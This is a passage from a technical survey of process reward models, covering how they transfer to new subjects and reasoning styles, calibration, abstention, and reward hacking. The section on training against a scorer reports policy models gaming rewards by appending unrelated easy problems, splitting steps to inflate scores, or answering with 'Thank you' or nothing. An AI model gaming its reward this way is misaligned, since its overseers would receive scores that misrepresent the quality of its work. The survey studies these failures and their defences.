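A hospital that used a mathematics PRM to check a current reasoning model's work on real patients' cases would face all four shifts at once. A PRM trained on medical exam questions would reduce the shift in subject, but the other three would remain. Even if the hospital changed nothing, each update from its supplier would bring a new policy model and probably a new style. Training the policy model to score well with the PRM causes a further shift.

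Most studies vary only one or two of these conditions, so there is little evidence on what happens when all four change together.

### A new subject

Mathematics PRMs seem to transfer better to subjects that more closely resemble mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on MMLU-Pro, the 14-subject question set that Lee and colleagues later used. The policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's lowest step score determined the weight of its vote. The table shows how many percentage points two of the PRMs added to a simple vote.

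| Subject | Simple vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the Qwen PRM's gains in law, biology and philosophy amount to about half a question each.

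Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on up to 500 questions from each subject. In law, they report a gain of 7.9% over a simple vote, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. But their table lists law gains of 0.35 points for the Qwen PRM and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd, so the comparison may use a different number of solutions or Math-Shepherd's figure by mistake. If the 7.9% means percentage points, the gain is about 11 of the 145 law questions.

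VersaPRM might have learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions. To test this, the team trained one PRM on just the mathematics part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects itself helped.

But VersaPRM's training data covered all 14 subjects in these tests. The results show that adding a subject to the training data helps in that subject, but not that a PRM trained on many subjects can handle one absent from its training data.

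Training a process reward model on a new subject also requires reliable labels. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label the steps, checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When they withheld the answer key and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on solutions the model had first labelled error-free fell from 83% to 7%. Labelling could be much harder in clinical work, where there is often no answer key.

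Mathematics PRMs transfer better to programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter model, one on mathematical solutions and the other on programming solutions. Each PRM then picked the best of several programs. The table shows their average results on four programming tests.

| Policy model | Single attempt | Simple vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
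|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 combinations of policy model and test, tied in two and did worse in two. This doesn't show that mathematics is better training for judging code, because the code PRM may have learned from worse labels. The mathematical data included human labels, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. A language model labelled the programming data.

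Programming also resembles mathematics in that the problem statement contains nearly everything the solver needs. Medical problems require more outside information, which may be why PRMs trained on mathematics miss most clinical errors.

The mathematics PRM's lead over a simple vote shrinks from 4.6 points with the smallest policy model to 1.1 points with QwQ-32B-Preview, the only reasoning model of the three. That could be because stronger models leave less room for improvement, or because the PRM is worse at judging long exploratory reasoning.

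### A new style of reasoning

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility by comparing four standard mathematical models, which write an ordinary solution, with three reasoning models, all on mathematics. Each policy model wrote five candidates for every step, with a blank line marking the end of a step. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored the candidates, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution.

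The table shows accuracy without the PRM, then with it.

| Policy model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
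| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

All 12 results for the standard models improved. The paper gives the largest relative gain as 75% in one place and 70% in another. But eight of the nine results for reasoning models got worse, with relative losses of up to 14%.

The exception is R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 24% to 41.5%, one of the largest relative gains in the table. Dontsov and colleagues don't discuss this result, although it contradicts their conclusion that the PRM consistently fails to help reasoning models. It may be an error, because it is the only result with the PRM that exceeds the share of problems the same model solved at least once in four unguided attempts, which here was 32%.

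In some cases the PRM also had little room to improve results. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH500 problems with one attempt and 75% with four. That could explain why the PRM didn't help, but not why results got worse.

The PRM helped DeepSeekMath-7B a lot, even though that model had also been trained with reinforcement learning. It had not learned to reason at length, so the team suspects that long reasoning causes the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

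### Does the PRM score the formatting?

Dontsov and colleagues argue that the PRM scores reasoning models by how their text looks. Their first evidence comes from linear probes, simple formulas that predict one quantity from a model's internal values. The PRM processes text through 28 layers, and the early layers tend to represent wording more than meaning. For each policy model, the team took 12,000 steps and fitted a probe at every layer to predict the score the PRM would eventually give.

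R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains, was near zero in the early layers of standard models and rose mainly in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer, so much of the score was predictable before the PRM had done most of its processing.

For the second piece of evidence, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked at layer 15 for features that respond more to reasoning models' text, using

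preference = a_r / (a_r + a_s),

where a_r is the feature's average activity on text from reasoning models and a_s is its average on text from standard models. A feature with averages of 3 and 1 gets 0.75, which is above the cutoff of 0.7. Fifty features passed this and further statistical tests. Ten responded to mathematical content, such as the words "remainder" and "slope". The other 40 responded to formatting, including white space, special characters and punctuation.

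This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. The team searched for features that distinguish two styles of writing, so they would probably have found many formatting features even in a PRM that judged the mathematics well. To show that formatting affects the scores, they could have reformatted the same reasoning, or switched those features off, and scored it again, but they report no such test. The high R² has a similar limitation, because a score predictable from early layers may still depend on the mathematics that later layers process.

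The way the team divided the text could also distort the PRM's scores. One of the paper's examples asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. R1-Distill-Llama-8B finds the answer early, then tries a general formula it recalls for such sums. It rejects the formula after getting −3/2 instead of −1 for the first two terms. The formula is false, but testing it is a useful check. If a blank line puts the formula and its test in separate blocks, a PRM could give the formula a low score, and the selection would remove that check. Other blocks contain only remarks such as "let me think", with no claim to score.

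Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one PRM and three reasoning models, and that they didn't explore other ways of selecting steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, suggests that the selection method matters. It used the same PRM on MATH500 to choose among 64 complete solutions and to guide a beam search.

| Policy model | Single attempt | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
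|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

The PRM improved both reasoning models, including one that Dontsov and colleagues also tested. Beam search worked better than best-of-64 for the standard models but worse for the reasoning models. So this PRM may be able to judge a finished chain of exploratory reasoning but be less reliable at choosing the next step in an unfinished one.

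Even that may be too pessimistic. When Park and colleagues adjusted the PRM's scores and used them to decide how many candidates to write per step, beam search reached 85.4% and 87.4% with the two reasoning models, using less than half the computation. The comparison doesn't include a simple vote, which might have achieved much of the gain from best-of-64 without a PRM.

Zeng and colleagues also tried VersaPRM on law solutions by the full DeepSeek-R1. With 16 solutions per question, its weighted vote was slightly better than a simple vote, although VersaPRM was trained on solutions by a small standard model. A PRM can therefore help somewhat with reasoning models' text, but the gains depend on the PRM and how developers use it.

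### Who finishes the solution?

A new policy model can make a score wrong even if the style, subject and difficulty stay the same. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates how often the completer would succeed from a given step, but the policy model in use may succeed more or less often. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in such a score into two parts:

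r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here r is the PRM's score for a step, q₁ is the chance of success if the completer continues from that step, and q₂ is the chance if the policy model in use continues instead. Qiao and colleagues attribute r − q₁ to "PRM uncertainty", which comes from limited data and imperfect training, and q₁ − q₂ to "policy uncertainty", which comes from the switch from the completer to the policy model.

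Suppose the completer would succeed 80% of the time from a given step, and the PRM scores that step 0.85. The table shows the error for three models that might continue from there.

| Model that continues | Chance of success | PRM's own error | Effect of the change of model | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The completer | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| A weaker model | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
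| A stronger model | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

More training data from the same completer could remove the 0.05 but not the 0.30.

To measure the two parts, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on mathematics problems with images. Its errors centred on zero for new problems from a familiar source, but were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. They then had a weaker model continue the solutions, and the PRM's scores were too high on average, more so on an unfamiliar set of problems. That last test changes both the problems and the policy model, so it doesn't isolate the policy model's effect as neatly as the formula does.

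The upward bias arises when the completer is stronger than the policy model, but a hospital that used an old PRM with a much newer model might get scores that are too low.

None of this applies to a score that means "this step is true", which shouldn't depend on who continues.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome happens. If 100 steps score 0.9 and only 60 lead to a right answer, those scores are 0.3 too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps across groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size.

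Park and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with six policy models, then fine-tuned the PRM to reduce it. They took 500 MATH problems, had the policy model write eight solutions to each, and gave every step a soft Monte Carlo label from eight continuations. The table shows ECE before and after fine-tuning for three of the models. The AIME questions, from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, are harder than the MATH problems used for calibration.

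| Policy model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Before calibration, the error for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 0.11 to 0.51 on the harder problems. Calibrating on easier problems removed most of it. Simpler corrections, which apply one adjustment curve to every score, didn't work well on AIME because how far a score was off depended on the question and the step.

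The lowest ECE in the table is weak evidence of good calibration. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME questions, so a PRM that scored every step zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. Park and colleagues warn that a scorer can get a low ECE by always predicting the average.

Some of the overconfidence may come from a difference in what the scores are meant to measure. If a weak model correctly sets up an AIME problem that it can't solve, its chance of success is close to zero, although nothing it has written is wrong. Park and colleagues would count a high score for that step as overconfidence. But the Qwen PRM's training labels came partly from a judge that checked whether each step was correct, and by that standard the high score is right.

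This kind of calibration makes a PRM better at predicting whether a model will succeed. A clinician who wants to know whether a claim is true needs a different kind, in which about 90% of the steps scored 0.9 are true. That kind of calibration requires people to check the steps.

### Cautious scores

Where a mistake would be serious, a developer may prefer a score that is usually too low to one that is right on average. Park and colleagues trained their PRM to predict several quantiles, including the 10% quantile, which the true chance of success should exceed nine times out of ten. For this quantile, the training penalty is nine times as large for a guess that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount. If the true chance is 0.5, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a guess of 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a guess of 0.3.

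They used this lower bound to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, the formula gives 2 attempts if p is 0.9, 7 if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. An overconfident score therefore leads to too few attempts. With the original PRM, the formula gave about one attempt per question, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.8% on MATH500, no better than without a PRM. With the calibrated lower bound, it scored 46.2% using 64% of the 64-attempt budget, close to the 47.6% it scored using all 64 attempts.

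Park and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this method. If the lower bound holds 90% of the time and C is 0.99, the chance of success is at least 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. But the proof assumes unlimited attempts, a scorer that always identifies a correct answer, and new questions that are statistically similar to the calibration questions. The last assumption fails under distribution shift, when a guarantee would be most useful.

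Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantiles before training, and its predictions can be inconsistent, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems by learning the whole curve of quantiles at once, in a form that prevents higher quantiles from falling below lower ones. They report much better calibration than quantile regression for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably. In one test on AIME, when they used quantiles above 80% to set the number of attempts, accuracy fell sharply with quantile regression but more gradually with their method.

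BayesianPRM, by Qiao and colleagues, lowers a step's score when its scoring layers disagree. It has 20 of these small layers on top of one language model. Another network gives more weight to the layers it predicts will be reliable for that step. The method then multiplies each layer's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that layer's score, so lower scores count for more.

Suppose three equally weighted layers give a step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.77, but the final score would be 0.60. If the scores were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, both the average and the final score would be 0.79. A step's score is therefore reduced most when the layers disagree, which can be a sign that the step is unlike the training data.

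On four sets of questions with images, BayesianPRM reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.186. With labels from the policy model under test, its ECE was 0.126, compared with 0.187 for the team's own version of Park and colleagues' method. Accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions improved less, from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a simple vote. On a separate test with human step labels, its overall F1 for classifying steps as correct or wrong rose from 59.8 to 62.2.

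Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction only lowers scores, so it works best when most errors are overestimates. It would make the error worse for the stronger model in the earlier example.

### Abstention

A scorer can also abstain, referring the case to a person instead of giving a verdict. A single score is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain, because a PRM's score of 0.5 could be a well-supported estimate of an even chance or could reflect a lack of information.

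*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) introduces BetaPRM, which gives each step a score μ and a separate concentration κ. Together these define a range of plausible values with a standard deviation of

√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

Two steps might both score 0.80, one with κ = 5 and the other with κ = 100. Their standard deviations would be 0.16 and 0.04, so a hospital could refer the first step to a doctor and accept the second. This works only if κ is reliable on unfamiliar cases. Qiao and colleagues found that BetaPRM's scores were slightly worse calibrated than an ordinary PRM's, with an average ECE of 0.286 against 0.257, but they didn't test κ as a basis for abstention.

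Park and colleagues suggest that a model could say "I don't know" when its calibrated chance of success is low. They didn't test this, and instead gave the hardest questions the most attempts. Their AIME results suggest that such a system might abstain often. With the calibrated lower bound, the six policy models used 91% to 100% of the attempts allowed. A question gets all 64 attempts when its lower bound is under about 7%, so most questions must have been near or below that level, and a system that abstained below 7% would have answered few of them. This could be right for small models on competition problems, but a clinic that had to review nearly every case would gain little from the scorer.

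### Retraining on new reasoning

The most direct remedy is to train the PRM on the kind of reasoning it will evaluate. VersaPRM did this for new subjects. Park and colleagues' calibration is a lighter form of this training for new policy models, in which the PRM learns from each model's own partial solutions.

Dontsov and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would solve the problem they found. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) presents a PRM designed for long reasoning traces and argues that existing PRMs are not ready for such traces. As evidence, it compares the scores that the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM gave to reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and by a Google model on 1,000 problems. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, although R1's were higher on average. But the overlap would be a fault in the PRM only if one model's reasoning was clearly better, and the comparison doesn't show that.

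The retraining method may also matter. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test of PRMs for AI agents that use software tools, compares three PRMs on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It concludes that fine-tuning on labelled examples tends to make a PRM overfit, or learn patterns specific to its training data, and that reinforcement learning is more promising for new tasks. A PRM retrained to work well with the current policy model can therefore perform badly with a later one.

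### Tests before trusting a score

A published benchmark score can help a hospital or law firm choose which PRMs to try. Before relying on one, it would need to run its own tests:

1. Collect recent cases and run them through the exact policy model, instructions and method of dividing steps that staff will use. Have experts label individual steps, and measure error recall and false alarms for each type of error.
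2. Keep some whole groups of cases for testing only, such as the newest cases, the hardest ones or those from another site. A random sample would resemble the calibration data too closely to reveal a shift.
3. Check what the scores mean. Of the steps that score above 0.95, how many are true? If experts find no errors in 300 such steps, the real error rate could still be about 1%, so a small trial can't show that errors are very rare.
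4. Reformat some of the reasoning without changing its content, by adding blank lines, replacing symbols or merging short steps. The scores should barely change. Then swap in a different patient's details, as Wu and colleagues did, and the scores for steps that depend on those details should fall.
5. Compare the PRM with cheaper options, including a simple vote and a general language model prompted to look for errors.
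6. Choose the threshold for referring cases to a person on one set of cases and test it on another. Report both the share of cases referred and the error rate among the rest.
7. Keep a fixed set of these cases and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the policy model. Experts will have to label the new model's reasoning each time, because labels for the old model's steps don't apply to it.

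## What happens when a model is trained to please the scorer?

When a PRM is used only to check finished solutions, it misjudges them only as often as they happen to fall in its blind spots. Best-of-N, tree search and training all favor solutions with high scores, and a solution can score highly because it is good or because the PRM overrates it. A system that searches harder therefore finds more overrated solutions.

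### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose 90% of a model's solutions are familiar and deserve a score of 0.70, which the PRM always gives them. The other 10% are unfamiliar and deserve 0.40. The PRM's scores for these are normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The PRM is therefore right on average about both kinds, and it scores only about one in 150 of all solutions above 0.70.

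| Solutions to choose from | Average highest score | Average true quality of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

With eight solutions to choose from, the PRM helps a little by avoiding the unfamiliar ones. When there are 512, the winner is an unfamiliar solution that scored too high by chance 97% of the time, and error makes up 0.44 of its 0.85 score.

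More searching doesn't have to lower quality. If quality and scoring error were normally distributed with the same spread, half of any rise in the top score would come from better quality, however many solutions there were. Searching does damage when errors have more extreme highs than quality does. That seems likely for PRMs, because a step's quality has an upper limit, while strange text can mislead a scorer in many ways.

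Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, report a beam search on a MATH problem in which Math-Shepherd's PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. When they rescored both steps many times with random parts of the PRM switched off, the standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step's scores and 0.03 for the correct step's.

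They also prove that, under simple assumptions, such mistakes lower the chance of a right answer by at least

T · ε · ρ · Δ.

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the chance that an unfamiliar candidate appears at any one step, ρ is the chance that it then causes a wrong choice, and Δ is the loss from each wrong choice. With 20 steps, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the total loss is 10 percentage points.

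Unlike search, training changes what the policy model writes. Each round makes high-scoring solutions more common, so a mistake that earns high scores can start in one solution in 150 and end up in nearly all of them.

### Extra problems and extra steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a generative PRM without human labels or an answer key. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. They then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. In the basic version, the PRM checked every step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the solution, which was the only reward.

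The policy model soon learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could already solve. The PRM scored the added problem and gave full marks. With two versions of the PRM, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds of training, and with an ORM the same collapse happened after about 400 rounds. Accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero.

The team fixed this with three format rules. A response earned zero unless it contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. With these rules, the PRM-trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on verifiable rewards. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, but the PRM-trained model also led on all six when the team averaged 16 attempts per question. This counts against the view of DeepSeek's R1 developers that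 a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, at least for a training run of this length.

The format rules didn't help when the team added a bonus for correct steps:

reward = 0.6 · y + 0.4 · k/n,

where y is 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and k is how many of the n steps the PRM marks correct. Take a solution with five steps, one of them wrong, so that k/n is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones raises k/n to 0.95 and leaves the error where it was. The policy model learned to do this. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and in 39 steps after 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

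Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. In runs without a penalty tied to the step count, the policy model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every component added to a reward gives the policy model one more thing to exploit.

Replacing the PRM with a reward for agreement among the policy model's own answers was no safer. After about 150 rounds, the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

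### Near-perfect scores without right answers

Tiwari and colleagues report the most extreme results. They trained a small policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition and rewarded it only for PRM scores. With a PRM from the Skywork series, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of problems solved never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score hit 1.0 within 100 rounds and accuracy dropped to zero. By then the policy model answered every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

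That sentence contains no mistake. The Qwen PRM checks for errors, and the reward was the lowest step score, so a response that made no mathematical claims contained no errors that would lower its reward.

The Skywork run produced elaborate solutions instead, and Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style. On problems from the 2025 competition, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the solutions without changing their mathematics cut it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% wasn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since the model still solved almost none of the problems. The PRMs also gave high scores to flawed reasoning in the team's other tests, which altered the PRMs' input directly.

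The 4% figure needs careful interpretation because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose and few good solutions to learn from. The experiment is strong evidence that PRM scores can approach their maximum without the model improving, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a capable model on problems it can sometimes solve.

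### Scoring by the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the trouble on how training algorithms add up step scores. Normally, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's reward, and gives later steps nothing. Here is how the two compare on an invented solution whose third step is wrong:

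| Step | PRM's reward | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When step scores are added together, even a wrong step gets a little credit, and the policy model can most easily raise its total by writing more steps of a kind the process reward model (PRM) scores highly. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the PRM gave high scores to planning, and the policy model learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

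PURE stayed stable for over 200 rounds and reached 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from verifiable rewards. It also matched their accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many rounds. But hacking returned around round 270, when the policy model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it can't detect when a harmless remark is the entire answer. The collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw seems to come from the same weakness. Using the minimum step score is a sensible way to judge a complete chain, as in the earlier comparison of scoring rules, but as a training target it rewards the model for saying as little as possible.

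### Bringing back the final answer

Because an empty response can't pass a check of its final answer, Cheng and colleagues added verifiable rewards for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every answer and tried two ways of adding a PRM. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same five tests, but they measured accuracy differently, so figures can be compared only within each team's results.

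| Team | Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Final answers | 48.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Worst step score | 49.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Worst step score, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Final answers | 49.9% |
| Ye and colleagues | Final answers plus the average step score | 47.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Final answers, with the PRM as a filter | 51.7% |

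The 53.3% average overstates the benefit of the mixed reward. Nearly all of the mixed-reward model's lead over the PRM-only model comes from one test, AMC23, where it got nine more of the 40 questions right. On the other four tests, it averaged about 46%, against 45% for the PRM-only model. The mixed reward also did better with two other base models, by two and three points, and training with it was much more stable.

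Even so, checking answers isn't a complete defence. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores when training another base model, training collapsed at round 365. Some solutions with right answers had become long and repetitive. The answer check accepted them, and within five rounds such solutions became dominant.

Ye and colleagues found that adding the average step score to the outcome reward made the policy model verbose, repetitive, and less accurate than a model trained without a PRM. Their alternative, PROF, uses the PRM's score to select which solutions to train on, never as a reward. Suppose the policy model writes 16 solutions to a problem, 10 right and 6 wrong. PROF keeps the four right ones with the highest average step scores and the four wrong ones with the lowest. It then trains on those eight with the ordinary reward for right answers, so a high step score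 earns a wrong solution no reward.

The gains from PROF are small. With a Llama model, whose writing differs from the Qwen solutions the PRM was mostly trained on, blending cut accuracy from a baseline of 23.6% to 15.7%. Filtering only the correct answers raised accuracy from that baseline to 25.4%, but filtering both correct and incorrect answers lowered it to 22.7%.

Ye and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, to look for flaws in the reasoning behind right answers. It found them in 6% of cases after PROF and in 8% after training on final answers alone. The filter isn't very selective. In a sample from the untrained model, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed.

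### Testing with an independent scorer

Cheng and colleagues could see when hacking began because they kept checking final answers without using the results in training. The PRM's score went up while the share of right answers fell. A developer who trains a model to write clinical notes or legal memos often has no answer key, and so needs another measure that is not used in training, such as expert review or a second scorer.

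Researchers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed 4,687 mathematical solutions in ways that shouldn't affect their correctness. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The table shows how often a solution's score rose by more than 10%.

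| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The 10% is relative, so a rise from 0.050 to 0.056 counts. RLHFlow-PRM's steadiness is also weak evidence in its favor, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness. Still, the PRMs differ widely, and the differences suggest what a policy model would learn to do if trained with each one.

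Part of the effect of padding is simple arithmetic. If the solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes it by

m/(k + m) · (average score of the new steps − average score of the old ones).

Adding four restatements that score 0.9 each to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average score to 0.75. Restatements slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's scores overall, but they raised them in 22.4% of cases, and those cases are enough for a model to learn to add restatements during training.

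Shihab and colleagues tried three ways of detecting the altered solutions, using Math-Shepherd:

- Adding a second critic, a general language model, and taking the lower of the two scores. This was the most balanced method, with an AUROC of 0.72. In other words, an altered solution looked more suspicious than an unaltered one 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Abstaining when a score fell outside the usual range. This caught almost nothing, because the altered solutions' scores stayed within that range.
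- Penalizing length. This caught padding but not reordering.

A second critic helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the PRM's. If the training reward includes that critic, the policy model can learn to exploit the mistakes the two scorers share, so it makes sense to keep at least one scorer out of training.

### The same effect in search

Search can run into this problem even without training. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested two 7-billion-parameter models on grade-school and competition problems. Search guided by a scorer beat plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and it eventually did worse. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found no significant gain over best-of-N, despite using more computation, and reported that the PRM became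 less reliable deeper into a solution. That study used only 23 problems, too few to rule out a modest gain.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested whether it helps to search more carefully where the PRM is likely to be wrong. It trained a separate model to predict the PRM's reliability, and the search explored more possible next steps where predicted uncertainty was high. The uncertainty model worked well on new examples similar to its training data. During search, however, the method only matched ordinary beam search when used with standard policy models. With reasoning models, it made results worse, and the harm grew with the amount of computation. The paper attributes this to search producing unfamiliar text, on which the uncertainty model is as unreliable as the PRM.

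Song, Ma and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which estimates uncertainty from how much the PRM's score varies when parts of the model are switched off. They report better accuracy than other search methods on MATH500 and AIME. They used standard Qwen and Llama policy models, which may partly explain the different outcome. Their proof that the method limits the damage assumes that the PRM's varying scores are right on average. If every version of the PRM overrates the same step, the scores vary little and the method treats the inflated score as reliable.

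### Does the text still show how the model reached its answer?

Even if a model's steps are true, they may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the model actually arrived at its answer. A PRM scores only the text of the steps, and training on those scores changes that text directly.

In the immature teratoma case, training on a low score for the invented AFP result might teach the policy model to stop guessing. It might equally teach the model to leave out the AFP result and still reach its diagnosis by the same guess. The second outcome would score just as high, and the doctor would lose the only sign that something was wrong.

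Recent research on faithfulness has mostly studied other kinds of training, so it applies to PRMs only indirectly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its chain of thought under-reports the shortcuts it takes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of training models to reason more briefly and found that such training does not always make the chain of thought less faithful or harder to monitor. This is only limited reassurance about PRMs, because they reward particular content, while pressure to be brief acts on length.

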